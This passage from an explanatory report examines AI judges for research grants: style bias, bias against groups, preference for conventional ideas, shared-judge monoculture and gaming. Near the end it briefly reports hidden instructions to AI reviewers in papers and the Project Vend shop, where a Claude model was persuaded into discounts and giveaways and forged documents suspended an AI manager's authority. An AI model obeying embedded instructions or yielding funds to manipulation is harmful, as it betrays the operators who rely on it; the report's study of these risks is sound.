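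The simplest remedy would be to tell the AI judge to ignore style. Liu and colleagues leave this for future research. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried two shorter sets of reviewing instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which told it to disregard style. It still preferred confident versions at least seven times as often as cautious ones. In another test, they told models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then preferred the native-like versions about four times as often as the others, although it had no clear preference without that instruction. Instructions can make a model more sensitive to style, but we don't yet know whether they can make it less sensitive.

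A funder can test any remedy on past proposals. Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend checking AI reviewers with rewrites that change the style but not the content. A funder could make confident and cautious versions of a hundred old proposals and count how many would be funded in one version but not the other. It should also have the AI judge score the same version twice, since some proposals will cross the funding line by chance.

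## Bias against groups of applicants

Human reviewers usually know who wrote a proposal, so an applicant's sex, race or university can influence their scores. An AI judge could read only the proposal's text. That would probably make judging fairer in some ways, because several gaps between groups appear mainly when reviewers rate the researcher rather than the research. But women have also received lower scores than men from reviewers who did not know who the applicants were, so hiding identities does not remove every gap.

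### Gaps in who wins

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) did much to raise modern concern about bias in grant review. It studied the Swedish medical fellowships that Sandström and Thelwall later used to test AI, and found that women's success rate was half that of men. According to *Where are the female science professors?*, five reviewers marked each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods, then multiplied the three marks. Three 3s gave a score of 27, but lowering the competence mark to 2 reduced it to 18, so doubts about the applicant could cause a good proposal to be rejected.

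The two researchers had to go to court to see the scores. According to The Independent, they found that a woman had to be 2.5 times as productive as a man to impress the reviewers equally, and that applicants with a personal connection to the panel had an advantage. About ten years later, Sandström and Hällsten repeated the study. Connections still helped, but women did slightly better than men, according to *Gender differences in research performance and its impact on careers*. The 2.5 figure therefore describes one Swedish council in the 1990s.

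The racial gap at NIH has lasted longer. Between 2000 and 2006, NIH funded 17.1% of applications led by Black scientists and 29.3% of those led by white scientists, according to *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*, which takes the figures from *Race, Ethnicity, and NIH Research Awards* (Ginther, Schaffer and colleagues, 2011). After the 2011 study adjusted for applicants' education, training, earlier awards, publications and employers, Black applicants were still 10 percentage points less likely to win funding. From 2010 to 2013, the success rates were 11.8% for Black applicants and 19% for white applicants, according to *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards*.

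### An experiment that found little bias

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) tested the obvious explanation, that reviewers mark Black applicants down, in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*. Using the 48 NIH proposals and 412 scientists described earlier, they made versions of each proposal that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. Each scientist reviewed three proposals, two of them under white men's names so that the study's purpose would not be obvious.

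The names made no detectable difference to the scores. The researchers could also rule out a bias of half a point on NIH's nine-point scale. When they re-ran the analysis in 4,536 reasonable ways, 99.7% of the estimates showed no significant bias in favour of white or male applicants.

This result can be right even though the award gap is real, because the experiment compares the same proposal under different names, while award rates compare different proposals from people with different careers. A Black scientist may have had less mentoring or fewer resources while preparing the application. Bias could also enter later, when the panel discusses the proposal or NIH decides what to fund.

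Applicants' chances also depend on where they send their proposals. Success rates at NIH's institutes range from about 10% to nearly 30%, and Black scientists more often study topics that belong to the institutes with low rates. Suppose two groups write equally good proposals, and one institute funds 10% of applications while another funds 30%. If the first group sends 70% of its proposals to the stricter institute and the second group sends only 30% there, the first will win funding 16% of the time and the second 24%, even if no reviewer treats anyone unfairly.

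Half a point is also a large threshold, since the average scores of Black applicants and randomly chosen white applicants differed by only 0.37 points in a later NIH experiment. Forscher and colleagues saw no sign of bias, but a bias too small for them to rule out could account for part of that difference. They also left the applicants' institutions unchanged, so they did not test whether reviewers favour famous universities.

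### What happens when reviewers cannot see the applicant

That later experiment, *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021), did hide institutions. It used 400 NIH applications from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists. The researchers matched half of the white scientists' applications to the Black scientists' on features such as career stage and original score, and drew the other half at random. For each application, three new reviewers read the original and three others read a copy without names or institutions. The table shows the average scores, where lower is better.

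| Applicants | Identity visible | Identity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Hiding applicants' identities roughly halved the gap in scores, entirely because white applicants' scores got worse. The result was not statistically significant in the planned test (p = 0.17), which used the matched applications, but it was significant in the comparison with the random sample.

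Race itself does not seem to have driven the scores. Reviewers correctly guessed that a Black applicant was Black 58% of the time when identities were visible and only 28% when they were hidden, yet hiding identities did not improve Black applicants' scores. Reviewers may instead have given too much credit to well-known scientists and applicants from well-known universities, who are disproportionately white. Another explanation, from Nakamura and colleagues, is that the edited applications had lost useful context. A leading expert in a technique might have relied on her name instead of explaining the method. If so, applicants would soon learn to write for anonymous review and the effect would fade.

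When a funder has a fixed budget, only the ranking of proposals matters, so it makes no difference whether anonymity lowers one group's scores or raises another's. But anonymity is hard to achieve, and even after careful editing, reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group 22% of the time.

In 2021, a smaller funder began hiding applicants' identities in the first round of review for its young-investigator award. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* reports that applicants from prestigious institutions then lost some of their advantage. Women's share of invitations to the next stage matched their share of applicants both before and after the change.

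### Rating the researcher or the research

Canada's health research funder made a more direct comparison possible in 2014, when it split its main funding between two programmes. In one, ideas and methods made up 75% of the score. In the other, the applicant's leadership, productivity and contributions made up 75% of the first-stage score, and a one-page summary of the research made up 25%.

*Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2019) analysed 23,918 applications to these programmes and the older ones they replaced, of which 15.8% succeeded. After adjustment for age and field, women's chances of success were 0.9 percentage points lower than men's in both the older programmes and the new one that focused on the research, and 4.0 points lower in the new one that focused on the researcher. An earlier version of the study, *Female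 grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science* (2018), traces this larger gap to the first stage, where reviewers concentrated on the applicant.

Many applicants could choose which programme to enter, so this was not a randomised experiment. The estimate for the research-focused programme is also imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a 3.2-point disadvantage for women to a 1.4-point advantage. The study also does not show that the reviewers misjudged the women, because it did not adjust for publication records. If women had shorter records, perhaps because of earlier disadvantages, even a reviewer who applied the criteria faithfully would have rated them lower.

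A similar pattern in the Dutch Research Council's early-career grants led to a fiercer argument. In *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands*, Van der Lee and Ellemers (2015) studied 2,823 applications. About 18% of the men and 15% of the women won grants. Women received lower ratings than men as researchers, but not for their proposals.

Albers (2015), in *Dutch research funding, gender bias, and Simpson's paradox*, objected that the difference in awards could come from women applying more often in fields where everyone's chances are poor. The example of the two NIH institutes works the same way. Van der Lee and Ellemers, in *Reply to Albers*, accepted that the overall difference was no longer significant after accounting for field, but answered that women still did worse than men within some fields and that the difference in researcher ratings was separate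 evidence. Albers's criticism badly weakens the claim that women were less likely to win overall, but it does not explain why reviewers rated the women and their proposals differently.

The council responded by training panellists about bias and changing the wording of its calls. *Gender differences in Dutch research funding over time* (Albers, van der Molen and colleagues, 2024) found that women's chances of winning the early-career grant overtook men's around 2015. From 2012 to 2021, 15.1% of women and 14.2% of men succeeded. The data cannot show whether the council's measures caused the change or whether women's applications were stronger in later years.

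These cases come from different countries, and a broader review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, also reports that women who apply succeed about as often as men unless reviewers focus on the quality of the researcher. This is a reason to judge the proposal alone, which an AI judge can do easily if the funder gives it only the research plan. But the funder would then lose evidence about whether the applicant can carry out the plan.

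### Lower scores for women under anonymous review

An anonymous competition at the Gates Foundation gives the strongest reason to doubt that this would be enough. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, analysed 6,794 proposals that American researchers submitted between 2008 and 2017 for grants of $100,000. Reviewers saw no information about the applicants. Each read about 100 proposals per round and could rate one "gold" and up to five "silver".

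Women were about 20% less likely than men to receive a gold rating and 15% less likely to receive a silver one. Differences in topic and publication record did not explain the gap. Neither did differences in reapplication, although women were less likely to apply again after a rejection and repeat applicants scored higher.

Word choice explained more of the gap between men's and women's scores. The researchers took the 500 most common words in the proposals' titles and descriptions and classed each as "broad" if it appeared at similar rates across ten topic areas, or "narrow" if it appeared mostly in certain ones. Women used narrow words more often, and these words tended to go with lower scores. When the researchers adjusted for word choice, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

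Reviewers' preference for broad words did not help them find better projects. Those words had no relationship, or a slightly negative one, with applicants' later results, such as publications and NIH grants. Among funded applicants, women did at least as well afterwards as men. Reviewers may still have been responding to the research and not just its description, since a narrow vocabulary might reflect a narrower project.

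It's unclear how far this finding extends. The Gates reviewers came from many fields and from outside academia, so broad language may have appealed to them more than it would to specialists. Horbach and colleagues also doubted style as an explanation (see the previous section), which is another reason for caution.

### How an AI judge could repeat old gaps

A model can disadvantage women even if it isn't given applicants' sex. Suppose past reviewers gave proposals with broad wording an extra half point, and 60% of men's proposals but only 40% of women's used such wording. A model trained to predict those scores would learn to add the half point. Men would score 0.1 points higher on average (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4), even if the funder had deleted every name from the training data.

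An applicant's institution could have the same effect. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, applications from the institutions with the least NIH funding scored about 0.6 points worse, after adjustment for race, career stage and other features. A model trained on such scores could learn to mark down applications from those institutions, or applications that mention the equipment and partnerships that distinguish them. Retraining the model on its own decisions, as la Caixa planned to do with rejected proposals, could reinforce the pattern.

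The choice of training data can change which group benefits. Albers and colleagues describe an analysis of the Dutch council's confidential reports. The analysis found that men received better reviews, but that panels corrected for this when they chose the winners. A model trained on the reviews would learn to favor men, a bias the panels had removed. A model trained on awards from the later years might instead learn to favor whatever distinguished women's applications.

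Non-native English speakers face a related risk. The AI reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested mostly did not penalise plain but correct English, but a model trained on human scores could learn to. Among the human reviewers that Nakamura and colleagues studied, a rating one point better for being organised, well written and easy to follow was associated with an overall score about half a point better.

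### Auditing with altered copies

Altered copies of proposals can reveal bias against groups of applicants, as well as bias towards confident wording. A funder can repeat Forscher and colleagues' experiment on an AI judge, using copies of old proposals that differ only in the applicant's name, institution or country, or in the fluency of the English. The average difference in score between versions would show how much that detail affects the judge's scoring.

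Such a test can be very precise. Suppose a model's scores for the same text typically vary by 0.5 points from run to run. The difference between two versions of one proposal would vary by about 0.71 points, but the average difference across 500 proposals would have a margin of error of only about 0.06. The funder would need this precision. If scores were as tightly bunched as Gemma's were for UKRI proposals, a bonus of just 0.06 points would lift a middling proposal past about 8% of its competitors, so the half-point threshold that Forscher and colleagues used for people would be far too lax.

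Auditing human panels this way is impractical. A person who has read one version of a proposal cannot judge a second one afresh, so every version needs new reviewers. Forscher and colleagues contacted 6,775 scientists to find enough reviewers, and paid 446 people $300 each, or almost $134,000 in total. They had to change names in bibliographies and letters of support, and excluded 34 reviewers who had probably discovered that some of the people named were fictitious. Nakamura and colleagues needed 4 to 12 hours per application to remove identities and check the result. An AI audit would still need much of this editing, but the funder could reuse the edited copies whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

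A model could pass this audit and still treat groups unequally. Changing the names on the Gates proposals would have revealed nothing, because the reviewers never saw names. A funder would also need to compare the average scores of real applicants from different groups, then test copies of their proposals that replace broad words with narrow ones where the meaning allows. If the wording changed the scores, the funder would still have to decide whether the model was rewarding something useful. Kolev and colleagues could address that question only because they had tracked what the applicants did in later years.

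## Whether judges favour conventional ideas

Judges can be unfair to ideas as well as to people. Funders usually say they want original research, but scientists have long complained that reviewers prefer safe projects. The evidence partly supports this complaint, mainly for very unusual proposals. An AI judge could make the problem worse because it learns from past work, and because many funders could end up using the same one.

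### How reviewers score unusual proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases, hoping to win $2,500 prizes and improve their chances of a later grant. 142 scientists each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

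To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with about 12 standard medical subject terms. The researchers calculated the share of term pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if 20 of those were new, its novelty would be about 30%.

Reviewers' scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, but the most novel fifth scored low enough to make the overall relationship negative. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the study, estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

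Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they could not randomise the proposals' novelty, so they had to adjust for differences in topic, length and the applicant's record. They had the data to do this for only about a third of the reviews. They think reviewers misjudge ideas beyond their own knowledge, but they can't rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising.

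Reviewers also do not simply screen out breakthroughs. In Li and Agha's NIH study, described earlier, the grants with the best scores produced the most papers that became exceptionally highly cited.

### Seeing other reviewers' scores

Critics may be more persuasive than enthusiasts, which would make it harder for one enthusiastic reviewer to win the others over to an unusual proposal. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores that supposedly came from other experts, and could then change their own.

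Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The scales ran from 1 to 8 in one competition and 1 to 9 in the other. Reviewers who saw lower scores also wrote more about the proposal itself, often pointing out weaknesses, while those who saw higher scores were more likely to say they trusted their own judgement.

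The size of this difference is uncertain. Reviewers who had given very high or very low scores could usually see only scores on one side of their own. In the basic comparison, reviewers who had given middling scores and could see either higher or lower ones cut their scores by 0.63 and raised them by 0.56, which is hardly a difference. When Lane and colleagues compared the same reviewer's reactions to different proposals, the gap was wider, with a cut of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51.

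Such changes can affect who wins. Lane and colleagues separately analysed 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real opinions. Reviewers lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. The revisions would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

Lane and colleagues argue that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. This is plausible, but they did not measure how risky or novel the proposals were. Reviewers also saw only scores, and a written argument from someone who favoured a proposal might have changed more minds.

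### A funder that asked for risky research

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research, and the ERC reminds its panels of this aim. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, tested whether the panels acted on it, using 8,688 applications from 2007 to 2013. They did not have the proposals, so they measured the novelty of each applicant's earlier papers. A paper counted as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scored higher if the two journals were from distant fields. About one applicant in seven had recently written a paper in the most novel 1% of its field.

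Before adjustment, applicants with a highly novel paper won funding about as often as everyone else. But they were also more likely to have written a very highly cited paper, which greatly improved an applicant's chances. After adjustment for citations, number of publications, field and other features, having a highly novel paper was a disadvantage. The estimates imply that for an applicant with an otherwise 10% chance of funding, a highly novel paper lowered that chance to about 7%, while a highly cited one raised it to about 20%.

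In the published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), the penalty was strongest for early-career applicants and those outside the top institutions. Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that unusual combinations of journals capture only one kind of novelty. She suggested that many of these applicants work across several fields. She agreed that such projects are slightly less likely to be funded, and said the ERC is trying to correct this.

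Evidence from other countries is mixed. Veugelers and colleagues describe a Swiss programme for breakthrough research in which scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply but less likely to win. In French programmes for new areas of research, such scientists were also more likely to apply but were no more likely to win than other applicants.

Funders' choices may also affect what researchers do next. Early-career applicants who reached the ERC's final stage but were rejected later did less work that was highly novel. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these researchers had learned that novelty is not rewarded.

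### AI-assisted proposals look more like recent awards

Applicants' use of AI may be making proposals more alike. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed about 5,700 confidential proposals to NIH and NSF from two American universities, and the public summaries of about 131,000 awards. They compared abstracts from 2021 with LLM-rewritten versions, then estimated AI use from the words in each abstract.

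The researchers measured how unusual each project was by its semantic distinctiveness, which is the average distance in meaning between its abstract and those of all the projects the same agency funded the previous year. A language model turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to abstracts about similar research. The distance between two lists, treated as vectors *a* and *b*, is 1 − *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If an agency had funded only three projects last year, and a new abstract's distances from theirs were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average would be 0.3. The researchers converted these averages to percentiles, so a higher percentile means a project is less like recent awards.

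Qian and colleagues compared projects by the same researcher. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and 4 among NIH awards. The confidential proposals showed the same pattern. AI's writing style doesn't seem to be the cause, because abstracts from 2021 were about as distinctive after an LLM rewrote them as before.

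At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of funding. Funded projects with more AI use also produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but the number of highly cited publications was not significantly higher. At NSF, AI use had no significant relationship with funding or publications.

These results are correlations, and researchers may use AI more for their safer projects. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* reports that, as far as the team knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers, so the results don't show what AI judges prefer. They also don't show that NIH's reviewers rewarded conventional ideas, since the AI-assisted proposals might have won more often because they were clearer.

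### Why an AI judge could be more conventional

An AI judge could learn a preference for conventional ideas from its training data. If reviewers marked down the most novel proposals, a model trained on their scores, like la Caixa's, will probably do the same. Training the model on the results of funded projects instead might not help much, because few of those projects would be unusual. A general-purpose LLM is not trained on one funder's decisions, but its training data contains far more about established methods than about new ones, so it may rate proposals more highly just because their methods are familiar.

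A judge can repeat past choices even when its reasons are sensible. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two projects on AI-driven news systems. One studies English and already has data and preliminary results. The other studies a language with few speakers and would have to spend its first year creating a dataset. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if every panel does so, the smaller language will never get its dataset. An AI judge that learned to reward preliminary data would have the same effect.

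Averaging scores can also favour a proposal that nobody dislikes. On UKRI's six-point scale, a safe project with scores of 5, 5 and 5 beats an unusual one with 6, 6 and 2, which averages 4.7. The two reviewers who gave the unusual project a 6 may think it could start a new field, but they cannot score it any higher. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that funders typically use simple averages and that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

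But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. If reviewers generally mark novel proposals down, combining their scores differently will not solve the problem. Ten runs of the same LLM are also less likely than ten people to produce a strongly favourable dissenting review that a programme manager might notice.

The studies of novelty in this section all tested human judges. The claim that an AI judge would share or exaggerate their preferences is an inference from how developers train such models. There is also a reasonable argument that an AI judge would favour conventional ideas less than humans do. ERC panels mostly cover single disciplines, while highly novel papers tend to attract citations from distant fields. An LLM is trained on work from all those fields, so it might give a high score to an idea whose value specialists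 would miss.

A funder could test this on its own past proposals by measuring how semantically distinctive each one is, then checking whether an AI judge's scores fall more steeply than the reviewers' scores as distinctiveness rises.

### When many funders use the same judge

A preference for conventional ideas matters more if every funder shares it. Monoculture means that many allocators rely on the same or similar judges, so their errors coincide. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. They worry more about cases where the same algorithm, or different ones built on the same data, arbitrarily excludes a person in many places.

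Suppose a chemist sends an unusual proposal to five funders, and each funder's judge has a 70% chance of rejecting it. If the judges decide independently, the probability that all five reject it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If all five funders use the same judge, and it always gives the same verdict on the proposal, the probability is 70%.

Real funders probably fall between these two cases. Human reviewers share some tastes, and an LLM can give different scores in different runs or under different instructions. If the five verdicts were identical half the time and independent the other half, the chemist would be rejected everywhere 43% of the time. Disagreement between human panels makes funding seem arbitrary, but it at least gives unusual proposals another chance.

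However, the example assumes that the number of awards can change. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. The same is true of grants. Once one funder has supported the top proposal, the next can support the runner-up. With three applicants and two awards, one applicant always loses, and if the judges' rankings are random, each applicant loses a third of the time whether or not the funders share a judge.

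A shared judge can still change who loses. If it ranks every unusual proposal last, those will be the ones that go unfunded. With several judges, some of them might get funded, unless the judges all share that bias. But Hedden and Raghavan note that a bias may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses the same algorithm.

Monoculture can also make funders choose worse projects, even if the shared judge is more accurate than the judges it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen when two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Suppose two funders can each support one proposal, and there is one brilliant proposal among hundreds of worthless ones. A human judge ranks it first 40% of the time and an AI judge 60% of the time. Otherwise, they rank it far down the list. The table shows how likely each funder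 is to support it.

| Judges | Funder 1 | Funder 2 | Either funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use separate human judges | 32% | 32% | 64% |
| Funder 1 uses AI, funder 2 a human | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Both use the same AI | 30% | 30% | 60% |

Each funder does better with the AI, whatever the other does. If funder 2 uses a human judge, switching to AI raises funder 1's chance from 32% to 48%. If funder 2 uses AI, switching raises it from 28% to 30%. But once both switch, the brilliant proposal is less likely to get funded than when both used people. If the shared AI overlooks it, both funders miss it, whereas a second human judge might have noticed it.

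The loss can be much larger with more funders. Five independent human judges would find the brilliant proposal 92% of the time, while five funders sharing the AI would still find it 60% of the time. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) similarly concludes that when there are many firms, independent judges can do much better than a shared algorithm, even if each judge is much less accurate.

These results depend on the assumptions. In the example with two funders, an AI that ranked the brilliant proposal first more than 64% of the time would beat the two human judges even if both funders used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in a related model of hiring and concludes that, in that model, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared judge could combine many different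 algorithms and do at least as well as using them separately, although this may not be practical. The combination would work less well if the algorithms made similar mistakes, as the LLMs that Sandström and Thelwall tested may have done.

### How much exploration is worth paying for

The philosopher Shahar Avin argues that science gains from exploring because no one knows in advance where the most valuable discoveries are. In his computer simulations, scientists search a landscape whose peaks represent important findings. When the landscape was large, allocating funding partly by chance led to better results than peer review. Reviewers tend to send scientists towards peaks that are already visible, but higher ones may lie where nobody has looked.

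Unusual ideas can be good investments even if most of them fail. Suppose 100 conventional projects each produce 10 units of value, for a total of 1,000. If 100 unusual projects each have a 5% chance of producing 300 units and otherwise produce nothing, their expected total is 1,500. But if the chance is only 3%, the expected total is 900, and reviewers probably can't tell a 5% chance from a 3% one.

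Published papers offer some support for exploring. Veugelers and colleagues cite earlier work showing that highly novel papers receive more citations on average, and are more likely than other papers to be among the most cited, but also more likely to be among the least cited. But these averages probably overstate how well novel research does, since projects that fail completely may never produce a paper.

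A funder can also tell an allocator to reward novelty, but the ERC's experience suggests this may not be enough with human judges. One panel member warned applicants, "Don't be fooled by the ERC adage 'high risk, high gain'", and reminded them that feasibility matters too. The ERC has since dropped feasibility from the first step of its evaluation. An AI judge might follow an instruction to reward novelty more consistently than people do, but the funder would have to define novelty carefully, since some combinations of ideas are new only because they make no sense.

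Another option is to have judges rate a project's potential value and its chance of success separately. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) describes an experiment that asks some reviewers to list a project's possible outcomes, then rate the value of each from 0 to 10 and its likelihood from 0% to 100%. Multiplying the two numbers for each outcome and adding up the results gives the project's expected value. An AI judge could fill in the same form. But because the value scale stops at 10, a judge could not record that a breakthrough would be worth a hundred times as much as a modest success.

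## Gaming the judge and the cost of competing

Most tests of AI judges use proposals written for human readers. Once applicants know an AI will score their work, they can write for the AI instead, and a judge that ranked the old proposals well may rank the new ones badly. Gaming means raising a proposal's score without improving the project. It makes scores less informative, and the time applicants spend on it produces no research.

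### Buying a way over the bar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats gaming as a contest between two players. The "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The "Contestant" sees the rule and can then change what the Jury will see, at a cost. In one example, a school favours children whose parents own many books, because such children tend to do better. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

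An applicant will make a change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth to her. If a grant is worth *V* to her and each extra unit of score costs *c*, it is worth raising her score by up to *V*/*c*. An applicant whose score is less than *V*/*c* below the acceptance threshold can therefore reach it for less than the grant is worth to her.

In this example, a funder scores proposals from 0 to 1 and funds every proposal that scores at least 0.8. A grant is worth 10 to each applicant. Without gaming, scores would be spread evenly across the scale, so 20% of applicants would pass. The table shows what happens as gaming gets easier.

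| Cost per unit of score | Largest rise worth buying | Lowest honest score that can pass | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

The funder can respond by raising the bar. If it expects applicants to add 0.2 to their scores, it can set the bar at 1.0, so that only people with honest scores above 0.8 will find it worth paying to reach it. But then deserving applicants have to inflate their scores too. Someone with an honest score of 0.9 must spend 5, half the value of the grant, to reach the bar. And once the cost per unit falls below 50, no pass mark can keep out everyone below 0.8, because the bar would have to be above the top of the scale.

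Raising the bar also works badly if some people can game the judge more easily than others. An applicant with a professional grant writer may clear the bar while a rival with a better project and no help falls short.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if the costs of gaming have a simple structure, for example, when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For more complicated costs, the problem is NP-hard, so no one knows a fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that it is hard to compute even a rule that only beats its close alternatives, unless a common assumption about computing is false. The cost of turning one proposal into another probably has no simple structure, so a funder shouldn't expect a formula that makes its judge immune to gaming.

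An AI judge can still give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. Spammers can easily reword a message, but they can't remove the link to their malware without defeating the message's purpose. Similarly, a doctor can improve a paragraph about recruitment in minutes, but can't get a hospital's signed agreement to recruit patients just by writing well.

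### Practising on the judge

An AI judge is easier to game than a human panel because applicants can run it too. A human panel gives one verdict, months after the deadline. An applicant who has the funder's model, or a similar one, can score a draft, revise it, score it again and keep the changes that raise the score. Ding and colleagues paid roughly half a cent for each comparison of neutron-beam proposals. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $5.

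The changes don't have to improve the proposal to raise its score. Suppose each rewrite is equally likely to raise or lower the model's score by 0.05 points. An applicant who tries ten rewrites and keeps only the ones that raise the score would gain about 0.25 points on average. With scores as tightly bunched as Gemma's were for UKRI applications, that gain would lift a middling proposal past roughly 30% of its competitors. Because scores vary between runs, the applicant would need to average several runs to tell a real rise from luck, but this would add little to the cost.

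Practising on the judge can also lead to better projects. If a doctor arranges to recruit more patients because a model marked her trial down for having too few, she has earned the higher score. But she might gain as much by adding a confident paragraph explaining why the original number is enough.

A funder could keep its model and instructions secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this a weak defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Applicants may not need to know the model or instructions anyway, because different models' scores partly agree. If the effects of rewriting carry over between models as much as scores did in Sandström and Thelwall's comparison, a rewrite that raised a proposal's score by one standard deviation on a public model would raise it by about a third of one on the funder's model.

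Changing the model every round, or picking one at random, would stop applicants from exploiting the quirks of a single model, but they could still tune their proposals to what several models favour on average. Both defences also have drawbacks for honest applicants. Keeping the choice of model secret makes it harder for them to learn what the funder wants, and a new model may judge this year's proposals by a different standard from last year's.

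Some applicants may try to instruct the judge rather than impress it, and researchers have already found papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

### Persuading an AI that holds money

An AI agent that controls a budget is more exposed to gaming, because people can keep talking to it until an argument works. In 2025 Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs tested this in Project Vend, which put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over chat. Employees persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. After an employee pointed out that staff discounts made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced that it would end them, but it was offering discounts again within days, and the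 shop lost money.

A later phase of the project used newer models and added an AI manager to control spending, and the business did better. But when The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters used forged company documents to get the AI manager's authority suspended, and the shop gave its goods away.

The customers were trying to trick the shop for fun, the sums were small, and newer models are more capable than the ones involved. The shop is therefore weak evidence about how easily a current model would give away a research grant. Even with newer models, adding a second AI as a check may not help much if both accept the same false document. Applicants have far fewer chances to persuade a judge that reads each proposal once and cannot pay anyone.

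### What cheap writing does to a signal

A well-written application can be informative just because it takes effort. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal can separate strong candidates from weak ones if it takes the strong ones less effort. Suppose a job is worth 10 hours of effort to each candidate, and a carefully tailored application takes a strong candidate 4 hours but a weak one 12. Only the strong candidate will write it. If AI cuts both times to 1 hour, both will write it, and the employer can no longer tell them apart from their applications.

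*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used an LLM to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the programmer spent on it.

Before LLMs became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the programmer would finish the job. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

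Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures estimate what would happen if proposals became completely useless, and don't measure AI's effect so far.

The employers in the simulation were hardly worse off, because programmers competed harder on price and average wages fell by 5%. A research funder would not have this offsetting benefit, since applicants rarely offer to do the work for less. But a funder usually knows more about its applicants. On Freelancer.com, visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, whereas a scientist's publications probably reveal much more.

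Rees and Wilsdon want funders to focus less on the written proposal and more on the applicants and their records, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Records are harder to fake than prose, but the gaps between men and women described earlier tended to appear when reviewers rated the researcher, so this remedy for gaming could make funding less fair.

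### Bunched scores in a European fellowship scheme

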